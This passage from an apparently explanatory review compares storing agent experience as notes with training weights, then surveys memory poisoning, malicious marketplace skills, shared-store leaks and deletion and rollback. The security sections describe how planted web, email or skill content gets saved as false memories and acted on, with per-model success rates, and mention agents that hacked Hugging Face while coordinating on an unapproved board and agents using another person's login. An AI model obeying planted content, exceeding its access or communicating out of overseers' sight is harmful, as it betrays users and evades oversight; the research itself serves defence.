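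Byrnes's reason is that a model computes each token in a fixed number of layers, and each layer can build only on the results of earlier ones. The ideas in linear algebra also build on one another, so a student has to understand matrices before matrix multiplication, and matrix multiplication before eigenvectors. If none of this is in the weights, Byrnes argues, the model has to work through the whole sequence again for every token, and it runs out of layers before it understands enough to write anything useful. Its notes don't help, because they are only more text about ideas it doesn't understand. A human student might need weeks with the same books, but her brain would change as she studied, so a sentence that meant nothing in the first week could make sense in the fourth.

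A commenter under the essay objects that writing removes this limit. When a model writes a token and then reads it, information from the last layer returns to the first, so a long chain of reasoning can have far more steps than the model has layers. The model might write an explanation of matrices that its early layers can process quickly, then use it to explain eigenvectors. The commenter accepts that current models are bad at this but thinks training could teach them to write explanations suited to themselves. Byrnes replies that the textbooks already contain good explanations, and that no text could enable a model with no knowledge of the subject to understand eigenvectors within its fixed number of layers.

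Schuurmans proved that a fixed model with a store can carry out any computation, but this doesn't settle whether the store can replace learning in the weights. Byrnes accepts that a model could follow the steps of an abstract computer by looking them up, but he doubts that it could discover and understand new ideas that way. As indirect evidence, he notes that companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, that mathematicians haven't seen models invent useful new concepts, and that models struggle with unusual private codebases with many interdependent parts. But companies might buy data because training a model on common knowledge once is cheaper than loading it into every context window. And *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out that models have recently appeared to reach new insights in mathematics, even though they learn new fields less efficiently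 than a mathematician.

The argument is strongest for open-ended science, in which researchers invent concepts and then build others on them. It is much weaker for a supplier's date order, which a model can understand as soon as it reads the note. The commenter doubts that even AI research needs learning this deep during use, because statistics, computer science and machine learning already provide most of the concepts. Even if Byrnes is right that notes aren't enough, existing methods of training on experience may not be enough either, and he leaves that question open.

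### The case for both

*Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* (Dorovatas, Schwerin et al., 2026) proposes using an external store for fast learning and training for slow learning. The agent saves new experience at once and can retrieve it for the next task. Occasionally, while idle, it replays some of this experience to train the model, and can then compress or delete the records. The design borrows from a theory of human memory in which the hippocampus records events quickly and the cortex learns gradually from replaying them.

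Dorovatas and colleagues object to relying on text alone because long contexts take a lot of computation and often make models less accurate, and because a model with fixed weights can't adapt to a fundamental change in its work. But constant training also takes a lot of computation, needs careful adjustment at each update and can destroy old abilities, which infrequent training would have fewer chances to do. These are reasons to try combining stored text with infrequent training, but the paper proposes a design and doesn't test it.

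Letta also expects agents to move some memories from text into weights eventually, mainly to save context space, so its position is closer to that of Dorovatas and colleagues than its criticism of weight updates suggests. They still disagree, mostly about what has to go into the weights. Letta sees training as a way to use saved knowledge more efficiently, while Dorovatas and colleagues expect it to also give the model new skills and better generalisation.

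### Experiments that compare text with training

Most of these experiments use a training method called GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. The model attempts each question several times, and a checker gives every attempt a reward *r*. GRPO then calculates how much better or worse each attempt was than the rest of its group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

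With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, if two of five attempts are right, the right attempts score about 1.22 each and the wrong ones about −0.82. Training changes the weights to make attempts like the right ones more likely. If all five are right or all are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) compared GRPO with GEPA, a method that changes only the prompt. GEPA runs the current prompt on a few tasks, and a language model reads the results and rewrites the instructions. If the new prompt does better on those tasks, GEPA adds it to a pool. It picks the next prompt to improve from those with the best score on at least one validation task, so a prompt that is good only at an unusual kind of question can still contribute. Both methods started with Qwen3 8B and the same training questions.

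| Task | Before learning | GRPO | GEPA | Attempts GEPA used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: questions that need several documents | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer: checking claims against several documents | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| IFBench: following precise instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| PUPA: delegating requests without revealing private details | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
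| AIME 2025: competition mathematics | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math: mathematics | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA's average score was about six points higher than GRPO's, although GRPO used 24,000 attempts for each task. Almost all of that lead comes from the two tasks that involve searching several documents, and on the other four it averaged less than one point. GEPA may have done well on the search tasks because a useful strategy for them fits in a paragraph. Its prompt for HotpotQA, one of the two, tells the model to use its second search to look for whatever the first document mentioned without explaining, instead of repeating the question. GRPO did better on AIME, but the test has only 30 problems, so the six-point difference could be due to chance.

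The comparison was also unequal in two ways. GEPA received written feedback, such as error messages, while GRPO received only a score for each attempt. Learning in text has the advantage of being able to use such feedback, but the experiment can't separate this advantage from the effect of storing the result as text. And 24,000 attempts may have been too few for GRPO, since Agrawal and colleagues note that other projects use up to hundreds of thousands. The result shows that text can be much better when attempts are scarce, but not which method would do better with enough attempts.

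The same experiments support Letta's claim that text can move between models. Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to write prompts for Qwen3 8B, then gave them to GPT-4.1 Mini, a model from another company. Its average score rose from 53.0 to 62.0. Prompts that GEPA wrote for GPT-4.1 Mini raised the score to 65.2, so the Qwen3 8B prompts provided about three-quarters of that gain. GPT-4.1 Mini could not directly use the weights that GRPO had trained.

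*Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025), by a team at Tencent, keeps GRPO's groups of attempts but stores what it learns as text. The same model compares the five attempts at a question, writes down why some succeeded and others failed, and updates a list of lessons. After three rounds on 100 mathematics problems, at a cost of about $18, the lessons raised the score of a very large DeepSeek model. The paper concludes that guiding a powerful fixed model in this way is more effective than training a smaller one. All the models below could run code:

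| Model | How it learned | Cost of learning | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, 671 billion parameters | Lessons in text | About $18 | 80.0 → 82.7 | 67.9 → 73.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | Lessons in text | About $4 | 29.1 → 33.5 | 19.5 → 25.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, four separate training projects | Weight updates | About $10,000 to $20,000 | 29.6 → 56.7 to 67.0 | 23.1 → 33.3 to 59.8 |

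The DeepSeek model already beat all the trained models before it had any lessons, so its final score is weak evidence about which way of learning is better. The two Qwen rows give a better comparison because the models are similar in size and started with similar scores, though they weren't identical. The text lessons added four to six points, while training added 27 to 37 points on the 2024 problems and 10 to 37 on the 2025 problems. Training also cost thousands of times as much and typically used thousands of examples. For someone with $18 and access to a strong model, the lessons may still be the better choice, but the figures don't support the idea that they can replace training.

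Lessons written without any attempts didn't help the DeepSeek model, much like the skills that models wrote in advance for SkillsBench. Lessons based on attempts but without the correct answers raised its scores by only about one point. In a web search test, a smaller model, QwQ-32B, scored slightly lower on single attempts with the lessons than without them.

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) comes closer to a fair comparison. It tested learning in context, in the weights and in both on four benchmarks, using the same procedure for learning during use. Learning in context produced the largest gain of any single method. Training the weights with GRPO as well raised the overall average for every way of managing the context, and the best system combined learning in context with GRPO.

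The agents' behaviour helps explain the result. With saved experience, they spent less time repeating earlier exploration, but they sometimes skipped checks that the current task needed. Agents that also trained with GRPO still looked up less, but they inspected and verified more. Another training method, SDPO, didn't consistently have this effect. The agents seem to have learned from GRPO how to use their saved experience, which suggests that training and saved experience aren't simply competing ways to store the same lesson. The combined system also uses more computation than either method alone, so the result doesn't show that training is the best use of the extra computation.

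*Learning, Fast and Slow* describes a way to do both at once. It uses GEPA to improve the text φ and reinforcement learning to improve the weights θ, with the aim of maximising the same average reward:

$$\max_{\theta,\,\phi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y)\right], \qquad y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, \phi)$$

It keeps several complementary prompts instead of a single best one, so the weights don't adapt to just one set of instructions.

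### Between a note and a weight update

Some methods store experience as trained numbers without changing the model's weights. Eyuboglu and colleagues introduced one such method for documents, called Cartridges, in 2025. When a model reads a token, each layer computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which the model uses when it processes later tokens. The harness can save these keys and values instead of the text, but they take up a lot of memory for a long document because every token has a pair in every layer.

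A Cartridge replaces them with a much smaller, fixed number of pairs, which training works out in three steps:

1. A language model generates practice conversations about the documents.
2. With the full documents in its context window, the model calculates a probability for each possible next token in these conversations.
3. Training adjusts the small set of keys and values until the model gives nearly the same probabilities with them as it did with the documents.

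If *C* is the full documents, *Z* the Cartridge and *x* the conversation so far, the goal is

$$\min_Z\; \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p_\theta(\cdot \mid C, x)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid Z, x)\bigr),$$

where *D*<sub>KL</sub> measures the difference between two sets of probabilities and is zero when they are identical. Training changes *Z* but not the weights θ. The harness loads the finished Cartridge where it would otherwise load the documents.

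As with a note, the developer can delete a Cartridge without affecting the model or load it only for the tasks that need it. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* reports that models can sometimes combine such compressed memories to use knowledge from several collections. But like other saved activations, a Cartridge is unreadable to people and generally useless to other models. Making one also requires training, so a Cartridge suits a manual that an agent consults every day better than a message that arrived this morning.

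The same approach can store a way of working. *ReasonCACHE* (2026) trains a set of keys and values to improve a model's reasoning. It describes a range of options, from ordinary text to trained numbers that act almost like new weights. The trained keys and values stay fixed once the model is in use, so the method doesn't by itself let an agent keep learning. Dorovatas and colleagues describe work by Chen and colleagues (2025), who saved the keys and values from a model's earlier reasoning and found that they helped more on related problems than written summaries did. This suggests that a summary can lose useful information that the saved keys and values retain.

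Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, goes further and adds a small set of trainable weights to a model whose original weights stay fixed. Transformer compares this to putting sticky notes in a cookbook, which works for small changes but would take an impractical number of notes to turn the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual. Each LoRA adapter is small enough that a company could keep many, and it can remove any that cause problems.

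The remaining option is to move saved experience into the model's main weights. In one approach, context distillation, a copy of the model with the notes acts as the teacher. Training then adjusts the model until it gives similar answers without the notes:

$$\min_{\theta'}\; \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, \phi)\,\big\|\,\pi_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid x)\bigr)$$

The old weights θ and the notes φ stay fixed, and only the new weights θ′ change. This is close to the method for making Cartridges, except that the result goes into the weights. The model can also use the notes to generate questions, answers and further conclusions to train on.

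In the spreadsheet job, the developer could generate many short questions about Supplier A's dates and train the model to answer them without the note. This would save a few tokens each month. But if the supplier started writing the month first, deleting the note would no longer remove the old rule, and the developer would have to train the model again or add a note to override it. A general habit, such as checking row counts after every change, is a better candidate for training because it rarely goes out of date, applies to many jobs and contains no information about a particular customer.

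A commenter under *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes a slower way to get notes into the weights, and it needs no training by the user. If people publish their notes and documentation, developers may include them in the training data for the next model. The notes would then help first in the context window and later through the weights. This works only for material that people are willing to publish.

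### Can an agent write down everything it learns?

Some skill is tacit, so a person can use it without being able to explain it fully. An experienced accountant may notice that a price list looks wrong before she can say why. If much of what agents learn is tacit, they will leave it out of their notes.

An agent could keep the full record instead of a summary, but it would need far more space. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates that a million tokens of screenshots cover at most half an hour of an agent's work, and that eight months would take ten billion. If text and audio capture enough, about 40 million tokens might hold several months of experience. Even that is 80 times the space for memories in *Prosaic Continual Learning*'s example, so the agent would still have to leave out nearly everything or move it into documents that it opens only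 when needed.

The experimental results so far are mixed. Text worked very well for a search strategy that a model could state in a paragraph, while training added far more to the 32-billion-parameter models' mathematics. But the mathematics results also reflect a much larger budget. An experiment to decide the question would give two copies of one model the same attempts, feedback and computation. One copy would write notes, the other would train, and both would try new tasks after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 attempts. If the notes stopped improving the results while training continued to, that would suggest a limit to what the model can write down.

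The experimenter could then ask the trained copy to write notes for an untrained one. If these notes closed the gap, the skill could be written down, and the first copy had just failed to do so. If a newer model wrote better notes from the same attempts, that would also support the view that notes will improve as models do.

### Can many lessons work together?

A store with thousands of lessons can help with a task only through the few that the harness loads. This matters little when one lesson is enough, as with the date order. It matters more when a decision depends on many small lessons at once. As an illustration, suppose that a task depends on ten lessons and that retrieval finds each with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others. The chance of finding all ten is

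$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35.$$

A model doesn't have to retrieve what it learned in training, so all of it can influence each token, although the model may have learned some of it imprecisely. A large enough context window would also remove the need for retrieval, because it could hold the whole external store. That wouldn't help if, as Byrnes argues, the model can't make sense of many new, interrelated ideas even when they are all in its context window.

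An experimenter could distinguish between these explanations using invented rules that no model has seen, such as the tax code of an imaginary country. Some questions would need one rule and others five, 20 or 50, with later rules defined in terms of earlier ones. One copy of a model would retrieve rules from a store, another would have all of them in its context window, and a third would be trained on them. If only the retrieval copy failed as questions needed more rules, better search or larger windows would fix the problem. If the copy with every rule in its window also failed, while the trained copy succeeded, some learning would require changing the weights.

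Byrnes's linear algebra experiment is a harder version of this test, and it would be more informative if it included a copy of the model trained on the same textbooks. If the model with access to the textbooks could answer new questions about eigenvectors, his argument would be wrong. If it failed but the trained copy succeeded, he would be right that the knowledge has to be in the weights. If both failed, the problem would be how current models learn, and replacing a store with training wouldn't solve it.

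### Can weight updates leave old abilities intact?

Training a model on a new task can make it much worse at earlier ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. They first observed it in small networks more than 35 years ago. Sources disagree about how serious it still is. Transformer's article says that forgetting is as inevitable as ever in modern language models, and that some evidence suggests larger models forget more. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that larger models and broad initial training have greatly reduced it. Developers train language models in several very different stages, which wouldn't work if each stage erased what the model had learned in earlier ones.

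Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure forgetting. A larger model has more abilities to lose, so its score can fall further even if it keeps a greater share of what it knew. A lower score also doesn't always mean the knowledge is gone. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* cites studies in which the damage was mostly in a network's final layers, so retraining those layers restored much of the old ability. Its larger concern is that current models are still inefficient at using old knowledge to learn an entirely new field.

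How much a model forgets also depends on the training method. Dorovatas and colleagues cite recent findings that models forget less when they train on their own responses than when they learn to imitate supplied ones. Mixing old material with the new also reduces forgetting, but the developer has to keep the old material and pay to train on it again.

Other researchers are changing the model's design. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes two systems from Google. In Titans, a separate memory module updates its own weights during use when the input is surprising. Hope has several parts that update at different speeds, so the fast parts can take in new material while the slow ones preserve what the model already knows. In one test, models learned to translate two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. An ordinary model that learned from its context window lost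 much of its ability in the first language after studying the second. A model with three levels of memory kept nearly all of it. So new material can interfere with old material in the context window as well as in the weights.

These models were small. The largest version of Titans had 760 million parameters, and the largest model in the Hope experiments had eight billion. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who has written a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Hope's approach was probably "just making the model forget a little bit less." Researchers also prepared the data for the tests, whereas a working agent would have to decide for itself which of its experiences to learn from.

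A convincing test would be to train a large current model on its own work every week for a year. After each update, the experimenter would measure its performance on the new work and on a fixed set of old abilities, including some the work never used. A second copy would keep the same experience in a store instead. If the trained copy improved more than the second and lost no important abilities, the main objection to frequent weight updates would no longer hold. If it improved but slowly lost unrelated abilities, it would be safer to train infrequently, with a store holding new experience between updates.

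Even a good result wouldn't remove the cost of keeping separate weights for each user. A provider can serve many people cheaply because their requests run through the same weights at the same time. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* therefore predicts that weight updates will appear first where many people can share them, and perhaps later in companies that can afford their own model.

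## How can a store be corrupted, and can the damage be undone?

An outsider can corrupt an agent's store without access to it by putting false content in a web page, email or skill that the agent later saves. Researchers call this memory poisoning. The effects can resemble those of an ordinary bad note, except that an attacker chose the content. The false note is usually easy to delete, but by then the agent may have copied it into a summary, built it into a script or acted on it, and few systems keep the records needed to find and reverse all of that.

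### Why planted content outlasts the session

In a prompt injection, text from an outside source such as a web page acts as an instruction to the model. If the agent has no store, the text's influence normally ends with the session, when the harness discards the page. An agent with a store may save a note based on the page, and that note remains after the session ends.

Suppose a web page leads an agent to save a false note that the accounts department prefers one brand of stationery. A month later, the agent loads that note while handling an ordinary request. A filter that checks only the request will find nothing wrong. Even a filter that checks the note may classify it as a normal preference, because the web page is no longer in the context window. To catch the problem, the harness has to check content before saving it or record where each note came from.

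Most agents tested in *AgentCanary* (2026) rarely examined stored content as carefully as new material from outside, although Claude Opus 4.6 was much more resistant. Some designs also make it harder to check content in time, because a separate memory manager reads the conversation and decides what to save only after the agent has processed a malicious document.

An attack of this kind has to succeed three times. The agent must save the false note, the harness must retrieve it for a later task, and the model must act on it:

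$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{saved}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{saved}) \times P(\text{used} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

### How often does poisoning succeed?

How a store can be corrupted depends partly on how much access the attacker has. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) objects that some earlier studies let the attacker write directly to the store or use the agent with the victim's login. Another early attack needed only ordinary queries to the agent. Its developers reported that over 95 per cent of the malicious records got into the store and that the attack succeeded over 70 per cent of the time on most datasets. However, *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) points out that they tested it largely in idealised conditions.

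Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, assumed an attacker with less access, who controls a document that the user gives the agent to read but can't see or edit the store and plays no part in later conversations. They paired 700 documents with false memories, 500 about the user's preferences and beliefs and 200 about actions the agent should take. They tested 400 of the memories in new conversations without the document. The table shows how often each model saved the false memory with its own memory tool, and how often it followed the memory after the harness retrieved it for a related task.

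| Model | Saved, preferences | Followed, preferences | Saved, actions | Followed, actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 42% | 97.0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 54% | 91.5% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 69% | 6.5% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 83% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78% | 81.0% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 85% | 88.5% | 80% |

The harness retrieved GPT-5.5's false preferences for 92 per cent of related tasks, so the whole attack should work about half the time:

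$$0.998 \times 0.92 \times 0.54 \approx 0.50$$

Across the six models, Pulipaka and colleagues found combined success rates on related tasks of 41.0 to 73.9 per cent for preferences and 3.0 to 66.0 per cent for actions. The rate never exceeded 5 per cent on unrelated tasks, so a planted note about stationery, for example, is a danger mainly in tasks that involve ordering it.

Claude's low rate for saved actions seems to come at least partly from the model, since it stayed fairly low in more permissive harnesses. GPT-5.5's rate depended more on the harness. When a separate memory manager decided what to save, the share of false actions saved fell from 91.5 to 46.5 per cent. The attack worked in 24 of 25 attempts on the public websites of both ChatGPT and Claude. Pulipaka and colleagues used only attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory, so the result confirms that the problem exists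 in real products but doesn't show how common it is.

They also tested defences that add instructions to the prompt. One combination told the model not to form memories from outside documents and marked those documents as untrusted. With GPT-5.5, it cut the share of false preferences saved from 99.8 to 1.8 per cent, but with DeepSeek only from 96.2 to 68.2 per cent. Another defence used GEPA, the prompt-improvement method, to refine the instructions, and cut the share Kimi saved from 95.0 to 6.2 per cent. That share rose to 64.6 per cent when the researchers let the attack adapt to the defence, so a test against a fixed attack can make a defence look much better than it is.

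*MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents with planted content that arrived through user messages, tool results and other agents. Without a defence, the corruption rate was between 54.7 and 66.9 per cent, although the same agents were right on 91 to 97 per cent of clean tests. With a defence called memory sanitization, the rate was still 27.3 per cent. It was 8.4 per cent for the simplest attacks and 29.8 per cent at the next level of difficulty. Attacks at that level often spread the false content over several records that each look plausible, which may be why the defence was less effective against them. Planted content from tools and other agents did more damage than planted content from users.

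*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that saving and retrieving information freely helps agents with long tasks but gives planted content more ways to reach them. It also found that existing defences against prompt injection only partly protect against memory poisoning.

### Skills from public marketplaces

An attacker who publishes a malicious skill doesn't need to trick an agent into writing anything, because a user installs the skill. *MalSkillBench* (2026) compares such skills with malicious software packages, which usually run as soon as someone installs or loads them. A malicious skill runs while the agent works on a task, so stealing a password can look like a normal login step.

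*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) collected skills from two marketplaces in December 2025, about two months after Claude Code gained skills. It audited 31,132 of them and found at least one vulnerability in 26.1 per cent, according to *SkillProbe* (2026). Skills with executable scripts were 2.12 times as likely to have one. A vulnerability can be an honest mistake, so the 26.1 per cent isn't the share of malicious skills. The audit would also have missed malicious skills that the marketplaces had already removed.

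*SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a March 2026 Cisco report that a campaign called ClawHavoc had planted over 800 malicious skills in the ClawHub marketplace, about 20 per cent of its contents. *MalSkillBench* collected 703 malicious skills from public ClawHub repositories and concluded that most came from a few large campaigns. One attacker can publish hundreds of near-identical skills, so these counts don't show how many attackers there are.

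Marketplaces now scan skills automatically, but the results are hard to interpret. *Context Matters* (2026) reports that scans flagged 46.8 per cent of skills as suspicious on ClawHub, 23 per cent on Skills.sh and 6 per cent on SkillsDirectory. ClawHub may have more malicious skills, or its scanner may raise more false alarms. Scanning skills one at a time can also miss harm that arises only when an agent uses several together, a gap that *SkillProbe* identifies in the earlier audits. The audits measure what the marketplaces offered, so to compare them with the poisoning experiments, a researcher would have to install flagged skills in a test environment and count how often the agent did something harmful.

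### When several agents or users share a store

A shared store lets one agent benefit from another's work. For example, GPT-4o-mini improved when it used functions that GPT-4o had built. Wrong rules, private data and planted content can spread between agents in the same way.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the example of an agent that works for a research group. It learns one scientist's methods for growing crystals and saves them in a shared playbook. When a colleague later asks what the group is doing, the agent's answer reveals the scientist's unpublished work. This happens without anyone attacking the system, because the agent saves the methods as useful information and has no way to mark them as private.

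Labels don't always prevent such mixing. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), the store labelled each preference with its user, and the prompt for one set of tasks prohibited copying another user's exact preferences. One agent still failed to order its user's milk tea with extra ice after seeing that someone else had ordered the same drink hot. This example was selected from the failures, so it doesn't show how often the mistake happens.

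With login details, a similar mistake can change someone else's account. *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) tested agents with a shared store in AppWorld, the environment of simulated apps. The agents used another person's login mainly when the store had no login for the current user and just one from someone else, which read like the user's own record. Misuse nearly disappeared when the store also held the user's own login. In 29 runs, the agent passed AppWorld's official check while using the wrong person's login, so a test that scores only task success would have missed the problem.

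A stricter solution is to enforce access outside the model. *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization* (2026) describes a central program that decides which memories each agent may retrieve. In 450 trials with private memories, it never made one agent's memories available to another. But it doesn't check whether a memory is true, so a malicious agent with permission to write can still give the others false information about a user.

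Planted content can also travel through conversations. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a 2024 simulation in which an input that defeats a model's safety training spread among up to a million agents as they chatted in pairs. The survey also covers agents that pass on goals through shared files. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the OpenAI agents that hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 exchanged messages and files on a board that nobody had approved.

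### Six properties of a stored item

Ding and colleagues propose six properties for deciding how far an agent should rely on a stored item. Suppose an agent reads an email in June, apparently from Supplier A, and saves the instruction "Take 5 per cent off Supplier A's list prices."

| Property | Question | For the saved instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | What permits it to influence an action? | The supplier can offer a discount, but the accounts department has to approve the change |
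| Scope | Who may use it, for which tasks and for how long? | The agent that cleans Supplier A's lists, until the offer ends |
| Mutability | Can anyone revise, replace or lock it? | The department can replace it if the supplier changes the offer |
| Provenance | Where did it come from, and how has it changed since? | An email of 3 June, which the agent shortened to one sentence |
| Recoverability | Can someone reverse what followed from it? | Only if the agent recorded which files and payments used it |
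| Actionability | Is it information, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment to act? | A policy that changes every price |

Provenance and authority are easy to confuse. A complete record of the email shows where the instruction came from, but not whether the sender worked for the supplier or whether the department accepted the offer. Approval can also end, so if the supplier withdraws the discount in August, the agent should stop applying it, even though the note still matches the task and the email is still genuine.

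The properties also affect one another. Ding and colleagues recommend checking an item's authority, provenance and recoverability more strictly if the item can act, so a script that applies the discount and then pays the invoice needs more checking than a note about the supplier's opening hours. According to the survey, most memory systems explicitly represent only an item's content, so the harness has nothing to check the other properties against.

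### What does deleting a note leave behind?

In August, Supplier A explains that it offered the discount by mistake and asks the company to delete the confidential terms. By then the agent has used the note in several places:

```
email -> note -> summary of all suppliers
              -> search index
              -> cleaning script -> July price file -> payment
```

If the agent deletes only the note, much of the information remains:

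| Item | What remains | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Original note | Perhaps an old version or a backup | Erase the old versions, and delete the note again if anyone restores the backup |
| Summary | "Supplier A: 5 per cent discount" | Rewrite the summary from the remaining notes |
| Search index | The note's embedding, and perhaps its text | Remove the entry and rebuild the index file, then index the new summary |
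| Script | An instruction to multiply prices by 0.95 | Edit the script and test it again |

A keyword search for "discount" would find the summary but could easily miss the script, which may contain only the number 0.95. The next price list would then be 5 per cent too low, even though the agent no longer has a note about any discount. The original email may also still be in the inbox, and the agent could read it and save the same instruction again.

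In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026), deleting only the original record left as much of its content in the summaries made from it as deleting nothing, within the margin of error. Three methods removed the content completely in every setting tested: rewriting the summary without the deleted record, deleting the summary, and replacing the affected part with a marker.

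There may be many such copies. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) reports that the model in one memory system wrote 967 memories of its own from 2,795 messages in the LoCoMo conversations. The paper also examines the code of one version of Mem0 and finds that it copies the text of a deleted memory into a history table. Databases can keep deleted rows in unused space, and an index can mark an entry as deleted without removing it from the file.

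Searching for everything related to a deletion request is unreliable because a fact can follow from notes that don't state it. For example, one note might name the group that owns Supplier A, and another might record that the group gives the company 5 per cent off. In *MemCut* (2026), facts that depended on such a chain of relations were the easiest to recover after a clean-up in 12 of 16 configurations. The notes that implied these facts often shared few words with the request, so the search may have missed them.

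A more reliable method is to follow recorded links from each source to the items made from it, much as StateGraph does when a fact changes. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) recovered no deleted information when its system did this. But that system tracked every derived item exactly, so the result doesn't carry over to a system whose model freely rewrites and merges its notes. Following every link can also delete too much. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) warns that removing one message may mean removing a whole summary that used it, including facts from other messages. The agent can avoid this by rewriting the summary from the other sources, if it still has them.

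Deletion also conflicts with keeping old versions, which helped agents recover from mistaken corrections in earlier tests. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that hides outdated memories from normal searches but keeps every version for later audits. This works when a price changes, but not when a supplier wants its terms erased. Even products with a delete button may require several deletions. Ding and colleagues report that ChatGPT's users have to deal separately with saved memories, past chats, files and connected apps.

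### What would a rollback need?

Deleting information does not reverse its effects, which requires a rollback. Suppose the July order came to £2,000 at list price and the company paid £1,900 because of the false discount. Removing the discount from every note and script would still leave the supplier £100 short.

The simplest rollback restores the whole store from a backup made in May. This removes the discount, but it also removes everything useful that the agent has saved since. To reverse only the discount, the harness needs four kinds of record:

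1. earlier versions of the notes and scripts;
2. links from each stored item to the items that the agent made from it;
3. a log of which stored items the agent relied on for each action;
4. a list of actions outside the store, such as payments and emails, with what it would take to correct each one.

With these, the harness could restore the old script, recalculate the July price file and identify the payment. It can't undo the payment, so someone has to approve a second one of £100. Ding and colleagues distinguish between restoring the store, reversing a partly finished job and correcting an effect on the outside world. The last is the hardest because no change to the agent's own files can achieve it.

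A rollback can also cause new harm. If the harness restores the state from before the payment and lets the agent continue, the agent may pay the invoice again. Its new request may differ slightly from the first, so the bank could treat it as a separate payment. The harness therefore has to keep a record of the first payment's result and return it to the agent instead of sending the request again. It also has to check that the permission to pay is still valid, since restoring an old state can bring back a permission that someone has since withdrawn.

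The records kept for a rollback can also contain the confidential terms. Storing identifiers in the log instead of text could avoid some of this, and the log would still show which payment depended on which note after the note was deleted. But the agent couldn't then restore the content of a note deleted by mistake.

### How much research deals with recovery?

To see which problems researchers work on, Ding and colleagues classified 435 works by the operations they covered and the six properties they addressed. A work could fall into several categories.

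| Operation or property | Works, of 435 |
|---|---|
| Retrieving | 269 |
| Writing | 200 |
| Auditing how an agent used its store | 88 |
| Forgetting or deleting | 66 |
| Rollback | 27 |
| Mutability | 160 |
| Provenance | 153 |
| Recoverability | 112 |
| Authority | 72 |

Only 6 per cent of the works in the survey covered rollback, while 62 per cent covered retrieval. According to the survey, none reported how often agents recovered from corruption or what resources recovery took. The collection doesn't cover the whole field, but 171 of the works came from searches aimed at topics such as deletion, permissions and rollback, which should have made these topics look more common than they are.

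The exact numbers are uncertain. A second person classified 236 of the works without seeing the first set of labels, and the two agreed on 82 per cent of the labels for operations and 74 per cent for properties. After correction for chance, agreement was only moderate (Cohen's kappa was 0.58 and 0.44, where 1 is perfect). Of the 19 works that at least one of them marked for rollback, both marked 11. Even if the true number of works on rollback were several times higher, it would still be far below the number on retrieval.

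### Testing whether a system manages its store properly

Ding and colleagues also proposed a test, the Always-On Evaluation Protocol, and ran a small pilot. The pilot sends a memory system a series of events, such as a restart that repeats an earlier write, a withdrawn permission, a deletion request or a malicious tool result. The system then answers neutral questions about the current state, and ordinary code scores its answers.

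One score counts duties the system must carry out, such as recording a deletion or blocking a task whose permission has expired, and a second counts checks for leaks, such as whether deleted text is still visible. A system that stores nothing can't leak anything, so a single score would make it look better than it is. The main test used nine series of events, and the memory systems all used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

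| System | Duties met, of 15 | Leak checks passed, of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference program that applies the protocol's rules | 15 | 41 |
| No memory | 0 | 41 |
| Stored text, with each of three ways of loading it | 7 | 40 |
| Imitation of Mem0 | 4 | 38 |
| Mem0, in a local set-up | 3 | 36 |

The three systems that stored the full text usually detected when a value had been deleted, but they failed to report the current version of a permission, block tasks that relied on an old one, point out conflicts or log a rollback. Loading all the text instead of searching it did not change their scores. Mem0 did worse, apparently because it shortened events to facts and lost information about permissions and deletions.

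The pilot doesn't show that these kinds of memory can't manage such records. The reference program scored full marks because its developers wrote it to follow the rules, which shows only that a system can meet them. The others had no fields for permissions, deletions or trusted sources, and Ding and colleagues didn't test them with such fields added. The score for stored text stayed at or below 7 with three other small models, but this doesn't show how current large models would do. The gap also appeared in tests based on real actions in AppWorld, but there were only a few. The protocol checks whether a system logs a rollback, but the pilot didn't measure how long recovery took or whether the system avoided repeating a payment.

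## What do persistent stores change for safety testing?

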